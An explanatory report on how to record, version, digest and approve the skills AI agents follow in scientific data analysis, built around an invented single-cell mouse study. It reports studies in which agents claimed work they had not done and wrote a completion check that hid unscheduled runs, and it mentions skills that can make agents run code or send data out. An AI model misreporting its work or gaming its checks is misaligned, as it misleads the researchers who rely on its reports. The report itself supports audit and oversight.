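# Recording and auditing the procedures AI agents use in analyses

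## What has to be recorded when an AI agent does an analysis

In data analysis, an AI agent is a large language model that writes code, calls other programs and works step by step toward a goal. *scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of such agents on gene-expression data, defines the term in much the same way. A researcher types a request in ordinary language and gets back a figure or a table, often within minutes. Later, a colleague, referee or auditor may want to know which written method the agent used, in which version, with which software, and whether it followed the method. These details have to be recorded during the analysis. Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute, because the model retains only what the surrounding software has saved and feeds back to it.

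### From a request to a saved figure

A language model on its own only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, acts on that text. According to Modular's *Agent harnesses*, a harness keeps the state of the conversation, offers the model a set of tools, executes approved actions and returns the results, usually in a loop. A tool is any program or service the agent can call. A connector is a link to an outside tool or data source, commonly a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such links. Everything that enters or leaves the model passes through the harness, so it is the natural place to monitor an agent. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* makes this point about security and costs, and it applies equally to scientific records.

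A procedure is a written method for one kind of analysis, including its required steps and the choices it fixes. For an agent, a laboratory can write the procedure as a skill, which is a folder containing an instruction file and often scripts and reference documents. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a managed library of 163 skills. Only each skill's name and short description are always in the model's input. The agent reads the full instructions when it judges a skill relevant, and opens a reference document only if the instructions point to it. A skill can therefore be on the computer throughout an analysis without the agent ever reading its instructions.

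A run is one execution of an analysis, from the request to the saved result. Its configuration is the full set of settings in effect during the run: the model and its parameters, the instructions in the system prompt, the permissions, the enabled skills and tools, and the software environment.

Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) announces an application in which the whole path is visible. The agent writes Python, R or shell code and runs it in a sandbox (an isolated part of the computer), reads the folders that the researcher has opened to it, fetches data through connectors and saves the figure as a numbered version. With each version the application keeps five items, which Anthropic lists in its documentation:

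- the messages around the save
- a script for reproducing the figure
- the execution log, which holds the commands that ran
- the environment, with every installed package and its version
- the findings of a reviewer agent, a second agent that checks the first one's claims

If the script and the log differ, users should trust the log, according to the documentation. Anthropic warns that the reviewer checks claims against the log but does not repeat the analysis. The five items do not include an approval, so a researcher can learn from them in detail how the agent made a figure without learning whether anyone had agreed to that method.

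### What came before, and what an agent changes

Laboratories have long used notebooks, in which the person who did the work gives a dated account of it, and standard operating procedures, which set out the approved way of doing it. Scripted workflows brought the two closer together. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) reviews systems such as Pegasus, Snakemake and Nextflow, in which software executes a file that lists the steps and their dependencies. A reader with that file and the run's log therefore knows most of what happened. Even a saved copy of the software environment does not identify the data, the random seed or the branch that the run took, and Alnasir concludes that capturing the environment cannot replace provenance.

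An agent chooses its method during the run. It compares the request with the short descriptions of the installed skills and opens one, several or none. Alnasir discusses workflows in which a model picks the path. A record that task B followed task A does not explain why B ran instead of C. Explaining that requires the model's version, its input, the decision rule and the resulting branch. When the model is a language model, the rule may be only its interpretation of a paragraph.

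The agent also reads the procedure as prose. Python runs a line of code the same way each time, provided the package versions don't change. But an agent told to "combine the cells of each animal before testing" has to write the code itself, and it may add up the counts in one run and average them in another. Kassis and colleagues caution that the agent may also omit or reorder steps.

An agent can write a fluent account of work that it did not do. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 15 research papers each, following directions from scientists. Of the 135 papers, 68 claimed completed work that the agents had not done, and 90 did not match their own code. False claims of completed work varied widely by model, appearing in 12 of the 15 papers by Kimi K3 and 1 of the 15 by GPT-6 Astra. The absolute counts are somewhat uncertain because a language model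 did the grading, and Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found that a second model passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 reported numbers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Such a mismatch is harder to catch than an invented number, because a search of the files will find the number.

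### Six mice and two versions of a skill

This example is invented, but the statistical problem in it is real and common. A laboratory gives a drug to three mice, keeps three others as controls, and measures gene activity in 100 single cells from each mouse. A researcher asks an agent which genes respond to the drug. The laboratory's skill for this comparison has two versions. Version 1.2 treats every cell as an independent observation and compares 300 treated cells with 300 control cells. Version 1.3 first adds up the counts from each mouse's cells, then compares the three treated mice with the three controls. For one gene, version 1.2 gives a z-score of 4, meaning the difference is four times its estimated standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6 times in 100,000.

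But cells from one mouse share that animal's genes, housing and handling, and they resemble one another more than cells from different mice do. Suppose that the correlation between two cells of the same mouse is ρ = 0.1. If σ² is the variance of a single cell, the average over m cells from one mouse has the variance

(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the variance to what it would be if the cells were independent. With 100 cells, it is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so version 1.2 understates it by a factor of √10.9, or about 3.3. Correcting this lowers the z-score from 4 to about 1.2. The 300 cells in each group carry about as much information as 28 independent ones.

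A z-score of 1.2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.23, which is too low because the laboratory has to estimate how much mice vary from only six animals. The test should therefore use the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom (six mice minus two group averages). A difference then has to reach about 2.8 standard errors, instead of 2.0, to pass the usual 5% threshold, and the p-value rises to about 0.29. Measuring more cells would hardly help. With 1,000 cells per mouse, the variance of each mouse's average would drop only from 0.109σ² to 0.101σ², while version 1.2 would understate the standard error by a factor of ten. The result does depend on the assumed correlation, since at ρ = 0.01 the z-score would fall only to 2.8.

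Statisticians call the mistake in version 1.2 pseudoreplication. *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies* shows in several datasets that cells from the same individual are correlated, and notes that studies rarely address this. *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* describes a test on simulated data with no difference between the groups, in which methods that ignored the variation between animals still reported hundreds of differing genes. One skill in the library of Kassis and colleagues states the rule with almost the same numbers used here: "3 mice with 100 cells each is n = 3 (mice)".

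Version 1.3 sums the counts of all cells of one type from one sample into a "pseudobulk" sample, a common practice that *Removal of unwanted variation in pseudobulk analysis of single-cell RNA sequencing data* explains. Other methods are also defensible. *Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings* reports that the field has no consensus method, and lists statistical models with a separate term for each animal as an alternative. A real mouse study, *Temporal single-cell atlas of full-length Huntington's disease mouse model*, used both approaches. Their results agreed closely in well-sampled cell types and much less in a sparsely sampled one.

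The agent's general knowledge may not be reliable enough for this choice. In tests by Workman and colleagues, eight models averaged 27% accuracy at comparing gene activity between groups, the hardest type of task tested, and 70% at routine normalisation. The models dated from early 2026, and newer ones probably do better.

A reader could not tell from the score alone which version had produced it. In a comparison of three mice with three others, a score of 4 from version 1.3 would be fairly good evidence (p of about 0.016), while the same score from version 1.2 would be almost no evidence.

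### Five questions about one run

Suppose the head of the laboratory approved version 1.3 of the method in May, but the server still had version 1.2 when the agent did the analysis in June. The question of whether the agent "used the approved method" then includes four separate questions, with a fifth underlying them.

| Question | Where to look | In the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Which procedure did the laboratory approve? | The approval, with skill, version, name and date | Version 1.3 |
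| Which version did the agent load? | The harness's record of the files it gave the model | Version 1.2 |
| What actually ran? | The execution log | A test on 600 separate cells |
| Does what ran match what the laboratory approved? | A comparison of the log with the approved text | No: nothing adds up the cells by mouse |
| Did the method suit the research question? | The study design, the data and someone who knows the field | No |

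A version number alone is weak evidence of what the agent loaded, because somebody can edit a file without changing the number. A digest, a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file's contents, is stronger evidence because it changes if the file changes. A run manifest lists the exact versions, digests and settings that applied to one run. Pinning, which means naming one exact version to use instead of whichever is newest, is the usual precaution against a mix-up like the one in June. Kassis and colleagues point out that a pin records which instructions were available, not whether they were correct or up to date.

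The answers can differ from one another in almost any combination. An agent that has loaded version 1.3 may still test cell by cell. An agent that has loaded version 1.2 may add up the counts by mouse anyway, because much of the literature recommends it, and produce a better analysis by departing from its instructions. If the laboratory had approved version 1.2, an agent that followed it exactly would have run a bad test, and the record would have shown no departure from the approved procedure.

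Conformance, the agreement between what a run did and what the approved procedure required, has to be checked against a standard from outside the run. Lee and colleagues describe an agent that planned a set of experiments at two settings and then wrote a launch script that included them at only one. The agent built its completion check from the launch script, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though the agent had never scheduled four of the planned runs.

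### Provenance, audit trail, reproducibility and validity

Provenance is the record of the data and code behind a result, the activity that produced it and the person or organisation responsible. The web standards body W3C has a standard vocabulary for provenance, called PROV. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of actions and approvals that an organisation keeps so that someone else can examine them later. Provenance links the mouse figure to its sources. The audit trail also covers events that did not affect any figure, such as a failed run or an approval that the head of the laboratory withdrew.

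A record can be complete without being usable. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) distinguish transparency, which requires a system to record every action, from auditability, which requires that people can question the record, trace a claim to its support and reproduce a result. They draw this distinction because a scientist cannot read millions of lines of logs and code before every decision. In their own work, audit agents, which examine the saved record, found a case where test data was accessed during model development. The researchers identified the round responsible, restored an earlier state and repeated the affected work.

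Reproducibility means that the same data, code and settings give the same result again. It depends on materials that developers often withhold. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, finds that 83% of them release code but only 38% release the random seeds and run traces needed to rerun them independently. Running an agent's saved code again should give the same mouse figure, but repeating the request may not, since the agent can load another skill or write different code.

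An analysis is valid if it supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, whose software traces numbers in a paper back to the files that produced them, note that a successful trace does not make the experiment sound. The saved code of version 1.2 will return a z-score of 4 every time, but that score can still mislead. Version 1.3 can mislead too. If the laboratory processed all the treated mice on one day and all the controls on another, no method of adding up cells can separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the day. The execution log would not show this problem, and the rest of the record would show it only if someone had written down the processing dates.

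## Versioned skill libraries

A version number is useful only if it identifies the same files for everyone. If the head of the laboratory approves version 1.3 in May, the server in June and an auditor two years later should both be able to retrieve exactly the approved text and scripts. A skill is an ordinary folder, so software developers' established tools for naming the exact state of a folder also work for skills. But laboratories and vendors use several kinds of names, and some don't reliably identify the exact files.

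### What a skill folder contains

Agent Skills' *Specification*, an open standard that both Anthropic's and OpenAI's services support, requires only one file, called SKILL.md. It begins with a short header in YAML, a plain-text format for named fields, and the instructions follow as ordinary text. For the laboratory's skill, the header might look like this:

```
name: compare-groups
description: Compares gene activity between groups of animals in
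  single-cell data. Use for treated-versus-control questions.
compatibility: Requires Python 3.11+
metadata:
  version: "1.3"
```

Only the name and description are required. The optional fields are a licence, a note on the software the skill needs, a list of pre-approved tools the skill may use, and "metadata", where authors can put anything else. The standard has no version field, so authors who want to state a version put it under "metadata". The standard doesn't require them to update it when the files change.

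SKILL.md may sit alongside separate folders for scripts, reference documents, and templates or other fixed material. In the library that Kassis and colleagues describe, 105 of the 163 skills include scripts or their supporting files and 154 include reference documents. If version 1.3 of a skill contains a script that adds up the counts for each mouse, recording the version also identifies that code. But when the skill only describes the step in words, the version covers the instruction and not the code that the agent writes.

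### Installed, offered and read

An agent first loads a skill's name and description, which take about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) according to the specification. It loads SKILL.md and the other files only when it needs them.

Kassis and colleagues measured how much input space this saves. The 163 descriptions take up 14,246 tokens, about 7% of a 200,000-token model input. The complete instruction files would take up 482,506 tokens and would not fit. The reference documents add another 2.5 million tokens, about 84% of the library's documentation, and the agent reads them only when a skill it has opened points to them.

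Saying that an agent "had version 1.3" can therefore mean several things. The skill may have been in the laboratory's library, but nobody included it in the request. The agent may have seen the skill's description but not used it. Or it may have read SKILL.md but never opened the reference document that explains why the counts have to be summed separately for each mouse.

Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* advises organisations to log which skills they include in each request, because its programming interface (API) provides no usage statistics for skills. This log shows which skills were available to the agent, but only the harness's record of opened files shows which ones it read. Even that record may not identify the version. Anthropic's *Using Agent Skills with the API* explains that the service copies each skill into a directory named after the skill, without a version number, so a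 log entry for /skills/compare-groups/SKILL.md would look the same for versions 1.2 and 1.3.

Staged loading also affects where an author should put an important rule. Kassis and colleagues searched their library for explicit limits on what a skill is suitable for and confirmed one in only 10 of the 163 instruction files. The library's front page labels whole categories as research-only, but an agent that loads one skill doesn't read the front page. For the same reason, the rule about adding up counts by mouse belongs in SKILL.md.

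The model chooses a skill based on short descriptions, so it may confuse skills whose descriptions are similar. Kassis and colleagues scored the overlap in wording between descriptions on a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). For the typical skill, the closest other description scored 0.15, and the closest pair in the library, two chemistry toolkits, scored 0.40. They did not test whether agents confuse such pairs. If a laboratory kept an old version of its skill installed next to the new one, under a slightly different name, the two descriptions would score close to 1. Naming the skill in the request helps, and OpenAI's *Skills* recommends this to developers who want more predictable behaviour.

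### Version strings, provider identifiers and Git commits

An author can change a skill's files and forget to update its version string. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people can share skills inside plugins. According to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, once a plugin has a version string, its users generally receive updates only when the string changes. Claude Code normally copies the plugin's files at installation. If the author edits the files but not the string, existing users keep the old files while new users get the edited ones, and both copies have the same version string. A skill's name can also change between versions. In one plugin layout Anthropic describes, a skill without a name in its header takes the name of its installation directory, which can be a version string that changes with every update.

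A provider-assigned identifier is more reliable because the author can't forget to change it. Anthropic gives each upload of a custom skill a generated identifier that starts with "skver_". Its own document skills use dates instead, such as 20251013. During the beta period, custom skills had timestamps. The sample value in Anthropic's *Versions*, 1759178010641129, is the number of microseconds from the start of 1970 to the evening of 29 September 2025 in UTC.

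Each Anthropic version of a skill is a complete snapshot, so any file the uploader doesn't send again is missing from the new version. The version's identifier therefore refers to one full set of files, as long as the provider keeps that set unchanged. The identifier does not include the laboratory's own version number, such as 1.3, so whoever uploads the skill has to record both together.

It also has no meaning outside the service. Anthropic warns that skills uploaded to the API do not appear in Claude Code or on claude.ai, and vice versa. A laboratory that uses all three has to upload version 1.3 three times, and forgetting one upload could easily lead to the June mix-up.

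Git, the version-control program that most developers use, identifies each saved state of a project, called a commit, by a digest. It computes the digest from the files, the previous commit, the author, the date and the message, so changing any of these changes the identifier. People often refer to a commit by a tag, such as "v2.65.0", but a maintainer can move a tag to another commit. Kassis and colleagues give both the tag and the full commit identifier for the release they describe, which would let a reader notice if the tag had moved.

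A commit identifier covers the whole project, so it changes when someone edits an unrelated skill. Git also computes a digest for each folder, called a tree identifier, which changes only when something in that folder changes. If someone edits a skill directly on the server without committing the edit, neither identifier changes. Git has traditionally used the hash function SHA-1, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. The newer function SHA-256 is a better choice for files that somebody might have a motive to swap.

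### A digest of the whole folder

A laboratory can compute a digest of the skill folder itself, wherever the folder is stored. One simple method has four steps:

1. List every file in the folder by its path and sort the list in a fixed order.
2. Compute the SHA-256 digest of each file's contents.
3. Write a text file with one line per file, containing the digest and the path.
4. Compute the SHA-256 digest of that text file. This is the folder digest.

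The table applies the method to the invented skill. The digests are made up and have four characters instead of the 64 in a real SHA-256 digest. The last column shows a folder in which someone has restored the script from version 1.2 without changing SKILL.md.

| File | Version 1.2 | Version 1.3 | "Version 1.3" with the old script |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | 11aa | 22bb | 22bb |
| references/design.md | 33cc | 33cc | 33cc |
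| scripts/compare.py | 44dd | 55ee | 44dd |
| Folder digest | 66ff | 77ab | 88cd |

Someone who checked only SKILL.md would mistake the last column for the approved version, because the header still has "1.3" and the file's digest is correct. But the folder digest is different, and the list of individual digests shows which file changed and, in this case, where the replacement came from.

Accidental matches are not a practical concern. With n different folders, the probability that any two share a SHA-256 digest by chance is about n² / 2²⁵⁷, or roughly 4 in 10⁶⁶ for a million folders.

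The way the digest is computed causes more trouble than chance collisions do. The list of files must include their paths, since otherwise someone could rename a file without changing the digest. Running a Python script can leave compiled files in the folder, and some operating systems add hidden files. Either would change the digest even though nobody has edited the procedure. Git can also change it by converting line endings when it copies text files to another computer. A laboratory should therefore record which files it leaves out and compute the digest on a clean copy.

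Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, which documents the preview interface of Google's skill registry, lists a SHA-256 digest for the zip file of each skill revision. A zip file usually also stores when each file last changed, so two people who pack identical text can get different digests. The digest therefore identifies a particular package, but it can't show whether two packages contain the same method.

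A digest also has to be computed at the right time. If the laboratory first computes it in August, the digest identifies only what the folder contains in August. To establish what the agent loaded in June, somebody has to record the digest with the approval in May, and the harness has to compute it again when it loads the skill.

None of these names covers anything outside the folder. The header of version 1.3 specifies "Python 3.11+", which many releases satisfy, and a script that loads a statistics package gets whichever version is installed. Kassis and colleagues describe a subtler case in their library, where 40 skills have a helper script with the same file name. If two of these skills ran in one Python process, the second could silently load the first one's helper. The maintainers avoid this by testing each skill in a separate process.

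Some skills, such as the library's skill for validating laboratory methods, have scripts that use only what comes with Python. For others, the author can include a list of exact package versions in the folder, so that the digest covers it. The record of the run's configuration should show whether the computer had those versions.

### Pinning and "latest"

A request to Anthropic's API specifies a skill and, optionally, a version. If the version is missing or set to "latest", the API uses the newest upload. Anthropic warns that, in this case, an upload by anyone in the workspace "immediately changes what your production agents run".

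Suppose a student in the laboratory uploads a draft of version 1.4 on 10 June to try it out. The next analysis uses the draft, although nobody has changed the request or the program that sends it. An agent often needs several requests to finish a run, so the version could in principle change partway through.

Anthropic recommends "latest" for development and a pinned version for production. A harness that has to start from "latest" can still record which version it used by getting the newest version's identifier from the API once, saving it, and naming that version in every request of the run.

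Other vendors handle a missing version differently:

| Service | How it names a version | What an agent gets if nobody names a version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Generated identifier, or a date for Anthropic's own skills | The newest upload |
| OpenAI's hosted shell | Number, such as "2" | The default version, which a developer can set |
| Google Cloud's Agent Registry | Revision identifier chosen by the uploader | The default revision, which a new upload replaces |
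| Claude Code plugins | Usually a string typed by the author | The installed copy, until the string changes |

OpenAI keeps separate pointers to a skill's default and newest versions, and a developer changes the default with a separate call. A laboratory can therefore upload a draft for testing and make it the default only after someone approves it. Naming the version in each request is still safer, since another developer can also change the default.

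The protection applies only to skills uploaded to OpenAI. When the agent runs commands on the laboratory's own computer, the request contains a file path instead of a version, and the agent reads whatever is at that path. In that case, a folder digest is the most direct way to know what the agent could have loaded.

Google separates a skill from its versions more explicitly. Google Cloud's *Skill Registry overview* describes a skill as an entry that can change and a revision as a fixed snapshot, so reviewers have to name the revision they approve. But *Manage skill revisions*, also from Google Cloud, explains that a new revision automatically becomes the active one, and anyone who wants to keep using the old one has to switch back. Agents that use ADK, Google's agent-building kit, can also fetch a skill without specifying a version. The registry's skill functions left preview in November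 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Registry release notes*, and details may have changed since the preview.

Pinned versions become outdated. The June mix-up could have come from a pin to version 1.2 that nobody updated after the approval in May. A pin to version 1.3 would have prevented it, provided the harness stopped when it could not find that version. Pins also need to cover dependencies between skills. Anthropic notes that a plugin's dependencies follow their latest versions by default, so a new release of one plugin can change what another does without warning.

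Sometimes a laboratory wants to withdraw one version of a skill but keep it as evidence. Google Cloud's *Manage skills* lists five states for a skill in Google's registry, from draft to decommissioned. An administrator can disable a skill temporarily or mark it as deprecated, which lets it load with a warning. These states apply to the whole skill, so disabling it to stop the use of version 1.2 would also stop version 1.3. To block only version 1.2, a laboratory would have to leave it off its own list of permitted versions.

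Deleting the old version would also stop its use, but it would remove the evidence. In Google's registry, deleting a revision removes its files and metadata history. Anthropic's beta interface refused to delete a skill that still had versions, whereas the current one deletes the skill and all its versions together. Anthropic tells developers who relied on the refusal as a safeguard to add their own check. After a deletion, the run manifest from June would still contain the exact identifier, but nobody could look up that version's text. This is a good reason to keep the source files in the laboratory's own Git repository, as Anthropic advises. Its guide also recommends an internal registry that lists each skill's purpose, owner, current version, dependencies and latest test results.

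### A public library of 163 skills

Kassis and colleagues describe a skill library from K-Dense, the company that employs most of them, and they disclose that it is their own product. The library is a useful case because they computed almost every figure from one fixed release, published on 29 August 2026.

All 163 K-Dense skills have a version string, and an automatic check rejects any skill without one. These strings are independent of the library's release number, so Kassis and colleagues ask researchers to report both the release tag and the version of each skill they used. The last 100 releases appeared within 311 days, or about one every three days, so a laboratory that always installed the newest release could get a different library each week.

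The library names an author for 159 skills. K-Dense wrote 131 of them, outside contributors wrote 24, and 4 come from Anthropic's public collection. Another 4 skills name no author, so readers can't ask the author about them or judge the author's experience. Named authors may also have had help from a model. K-Dense usually starts its own skills from a language model's draft, which people then review and, if they have the necessary software, try out.

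The automatic checks mostly cover the skills' form. Every skill with scripts has a set of tests, but only 20 of these 105 sets run automatically when someone proposes a relevant change. Maintainers are supposed to run the other 85 on their own computers before a release, but the published files don't record whether they did. No check establishes that a procedure is scientifically right, and K-Dense leaves that judgment to human reviewers.

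Kassis and colleagues report no test of whether agents do better scientific work with the library than without it. They say such a test would need to keep the agent, model, tools and tasks the same, vary only the installed skills, and use an answer key that does not come from the skills. K-Dense has published tests of several individual skills, but Kassis and colleagues say these do not validate the collection.

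Research on other skill collections makes it hard to assume that a well-kept library improves the analyses made with it. Kassis and colleagues cite one study in which the benefit of skills nearly disappeared when agents had to find the right skill in a large, unsorted collection. They also cite a re-analysis of a cybersecurity study in which the benefit collapsed, possibly because the agents' tools already returned such orderly output that skills had little to add. Neither result transfers directly to the analysis of mouse data, so a laboratory would have to test its own skills on its own kind of data.

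### When agents rewrite the library

Agents as well as people can write skills, because a skill is only text and code. Some developers let an agent save what it has learned from one task for use in the next, and Kassis and colleagues cite several such projects. The identifiers still work in a library that agents write to, but they change more often, and it is easier to lose track of how an old version connects to a new one.

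After a difficult run, an agent might refine a skill by adding a line to version 1.3 that tells future agents to leave out any mouse with fewer than 20 cells. This may be sensible, but it changes the statistics. If the rule excludes one of the six mice, the t distribution has 3 degrees of freedom instead of 4, and a difference has to reach about 3.2 standard errors instead of 2.8 to pass the 5% threshold. Saving the edited file changes the folder digest, but the version string stays the same unless the agent also updates it. If the agent edits the skill during a run, the start and end of that run may follow different instructions, so the harness should compute the digest at both points.

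When an agent adds a skill, the existing skills keep their digests, but the agent may now choose the new skill over compare-groups because of its description. To explain that choice, an auditor needs the digest of the skill the agent opened and a list of all the skills that were available, with their digests.

Merging two skills usually breaks their version history. Anthropic's API requires a new version to keep the skill's existing name, so a merged skill with a new name starts its own history. Its identifier doesn't link to the two original skills, but the author can list their digests under "metadata". Anthropic advises organisations to merge skills only when tests confirm that the combined skill performs as well as the separate ones.

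Splitting a skill can do more harm than merging skills, because the agent may load only one of the parts. Suppose an agent divides compare-groups into one skill that adds up the counts by mouse and another that tests for a difference. Even if each part copies approved text word for word, an agent that opens only the second part will test 600 separate cells, as version 1.2 did.

Approval of version 1.3 of a skill library does not cover changes the agent has made to it. The simplest safeguard is to give the agent a read-only copy of the library and have it save proposed edits separately. Those edits then become a candidate for version 1.4, which a person can compare line by line with version 1.3 before any run uses it.

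### Signatures and unsafe skills

A digest shows that two folders are identical, and a digital signature also shows who vouches for them. The signer uses a secret key to produce a signature for the digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this content. Anthropic recommends signing Git commits for skills, computing a digest after someone reviews a skill, and comparing it at deployment.

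A signature remains valid after a better version appears. If the laboratory signed version 1.2 last year, a harness that checked only signatures would have accepted that old version in June, so the harness also needs to know which versions the laboratory currently permits. A signer can also sign a mistake, and a valid signature on version 1.2 would not have improved its test.

Skills from outside the laboratory carry a further risk, because a skill can direct an agent to run code, install software or send data elsewhere. Anthropic therefore advises organisations to treat installing a skill as seriously as installing software on a production system.

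Surveys have found vulnerable skills in public collections, but the number they find depends heavily on their method and on which collections they search. Kassis and colleagues report that *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found skills with executable scripts markedly more likely to have a vulnerability than skills with only instructions. They also cite *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), which found that automatic scanners alone greatly overestimate the number of malicious skills. Most suspicions disappeared when the researchers looked at the project that a skill came from.

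K-Dense's August 2026 scan of all 163 skills in its library rated 147 safe and produced 988 findings, 34 of them critical. Most of the critical findings came from rules that also flag a skill for using its own password to contact its own service, which is harmless. The maintainers had manually checked the 33 critical findings from an earlier scan and concluded that none was a real problem, but they were judging their own library and had not yet repeated the check for the August scan.

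A laboratory can't assume the vendor has scanned its skills. Anthropic offers scanning for skills that members of an organisation upload or edit on claude.ai or in the Cowork application. It does not cover skills added through the API or skills the organisation already had when it turned scanning on. Google added scanning to its registry in November 2026.

A scan result applies only to the files scanned, so it should be stored with their digest. K-Dense's hand-checked scan of 27 July covers 154 skills. The library had 163 a month later, so a laboratory that installed the August release could not rely on the July scan for the nine additional skills or for any older skill that had changed since.

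## Human approval of methods

A signature on a skill shows who vouches for its files, but people also approve plans, script runs and results. In the invented laboratory, the head approves version 1.3 of compare-groups in May. In June, a researcher accepts the agent's plan for the mouse analysis, clicks "allow" when the agent asks to run a script, and later signs the figure. A log could list all four decisions as "approved", although what the approver saw and agreed to was different each time.

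### Four decisions with one name

Someone who approves a skill version for general use sees its instructions and scripts, and ideally the changes since the last version and some test results. They can't see the data, because most of the analyses haven't been run yet. The approval covers every later analysis within the skill's purpose, so the approver should state limits, such as a minimum of three animals per group.

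An analysis plan applies a skill to a particular dataset and question. The person approving the plan can see how the laboratory collected the data, which animals the agent will leave out and which comparison it will make. This is the best time to notice, for example, whether the laboratory processed all the treated mice on one day and all the controls on another. The approval covers only this analysis and lapses if the plan changes.

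During the run, the harness may ask for permission to take a single action, such as running a command or installing a package. The approver usually sees only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 incident reports, gives the example of a prompt for "python3 setup.py". Approving this routine-looking command permits whatever code the script contains. In the mouse analysis, the prompt would be "python compare.py" for both versions of the skill. For jobs on a rented cloud computer, Claude Science has a special card that, according to Anthropic, shows the machine and the maximum billable time. A researcher can use this information to judge the job's cost but not its method.

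A person who approves a finished result sees the figure or report, and the log if they open it. Rob Brown of Sapio Sciences, a laboratory-software company, says in the trade magazine R&D World of experiments that scientists design with the company's agent Elain, "you're signing it, not Elain". Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, told the magazine that drug companies require a person to look at a model's output before it goes to an agency. Such a signature makes someone responsible for the content, but the signer already knows the result and may be less critical of a method that gave the expected answer.

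### What an approval record should contain

An approval record needs at least the person, their role, the time, the exact digest, the scope and the expiry. For the laboratory's skill, it might look like this:

```
decision: approved for general use
item: compare-groups, version 1.3
folder_digest: sha256:77ab...
person: (full name)
role: head of laboratory; did not write this version
time: 12 May, 14:05 UTC
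scope: treated-versus-control comparisons, single-cell data,
  at least three animals per group
expires: after 12 months, or when the laboratory changes models
evidence: changes since 66ff...; results of the test requests
```

The approver's role shows why they could make the decision and whether they were judging their own work. The time of approval lets an auditor check that it came before the run. An expiry date matters even if nobody edits the skill, because the model that reads it may change. Anthropic advises organisations to test a skill with every model they use, since some models may use it less effectively than others.

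The same six items work for the other approvals, with different contents:

| Approval of | Digest of | Scope | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill version | The whole skill folder | All analyses of the stated kind | A set date, or a change of model |
| Plan | The plan, which names the skill's digest and the data | One analysis | When the analysis ends or the plan changes |
| Single action | The command and any script it runs | One action, or a stated group of actions | After the action, or at the end of the session |
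| Finished result | The saved figure or report and its run manifest | That version of the result | None, but someone can withdraw it |

The record also has to show how the agent got permission for individual actions. A person may have read the prompt and approved the action, or created a standing rule weeks earlier, or an automatic check may have let the action through. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, notes that the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish one-off approvals from permissions for a session or longer. An auditor needs the same distinction in the log.

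Standing rules can be very broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows certain shell commands without asking. For 43% of users, the rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A researcher with such a rule would not be asked to approve compare.py, so an approval in the log would not reflect a decision about the mouse analysis.

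### Publishing a skill in Anthropic's organisation library

Organisations on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can share skills through a common library. Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization* describes three publishing settings. Under "Requires review", an owner has to approve each submission. Under "Open", members' submissions go into the library without an owner's approval. Under "Off", members can't submit skills, but owners can still add them.

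Suppose a student submits version 1.3 of a skill under "Requires review". The reviewer sees every file, the changes since the published version, the result of any security scan and up to three possible duplicates. The student can keep editing a private copy, but those edits stay out of the library until someone approves them as a new version. The reviewer decides whether everyone or only certain groups will get the skill, then approves it or sends it back with a note.

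This is a sound basis for approval, because the reviewer judges a fixed set of files and can see what is different. However, the items Anthropic lists for the reviewer do not include test results, a digest or an expiry date, so a laboratory that wants those has to keep its own approval record. The audit log records who shared a skill and with whom, but not the skill's contents.

Once a reviewer approves an update, everyone who uses the skill gets it automatically. That would have prevented the June mix-up, but it can also change the method halfway through a study. If a reviewer approves version 1.4 for future work, people still using version 1.3 are switched to it too. Users can avoid this by pinning a version, where the service allows it.

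Many organisations will not have the review step unless they turn it on. On Team plans, publishing normally defaults to "Open". On Enterprise plans without an earlier choice, it defaults to "Open" if security scanning is on and to "Requires review" otherwise. The scan looks for malicious content, so version 1.2 of the mouse skill, which has none, would pass.

Members can also share skills directly with colleagues, if the organisation allows it. When the author saves a new version, recipients get it the next time they use the skill, without any review. In Claude Science, an administrator can stop members from adding their own skills, but Anthropic notes that skills they added earlier keep working and that members can still edit them. Unreviewed methods may therefore remain in use after an administrator applies this restriction.

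### Who reviews the reviewers

Submissions from owners, and from anyone else whose role allows them to manage the library, skip review even under "Requires review". In a small laboratory, the head may be the owner, the main author of methods and the only statistician, in which case no one else reviews the most influential skills.

Anthropic's guide for enterprises recommends separation of duties: "Skill authors should not be their own reviewers." The library does not enforce this for owners, but a laboratory can by keeping the skill in Git, requiring a second person to approve each change there, and letting an owner upload only approved commits.

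According to the guide, authors should also submit an evaluation suite of three to five test requests with each skill. Some should trigger the skill, some should not, and some should be ambiguous. For compare-groups, these might be a treated-versus-control question, a request to draw a map of cell types, and a question about two groups of cells within one mouse. The tests should show whether the agent opens the skill at the right time, follows the instructions and produces correct output. Anthropic recommends rerunning the full suite before every new version goes into production.

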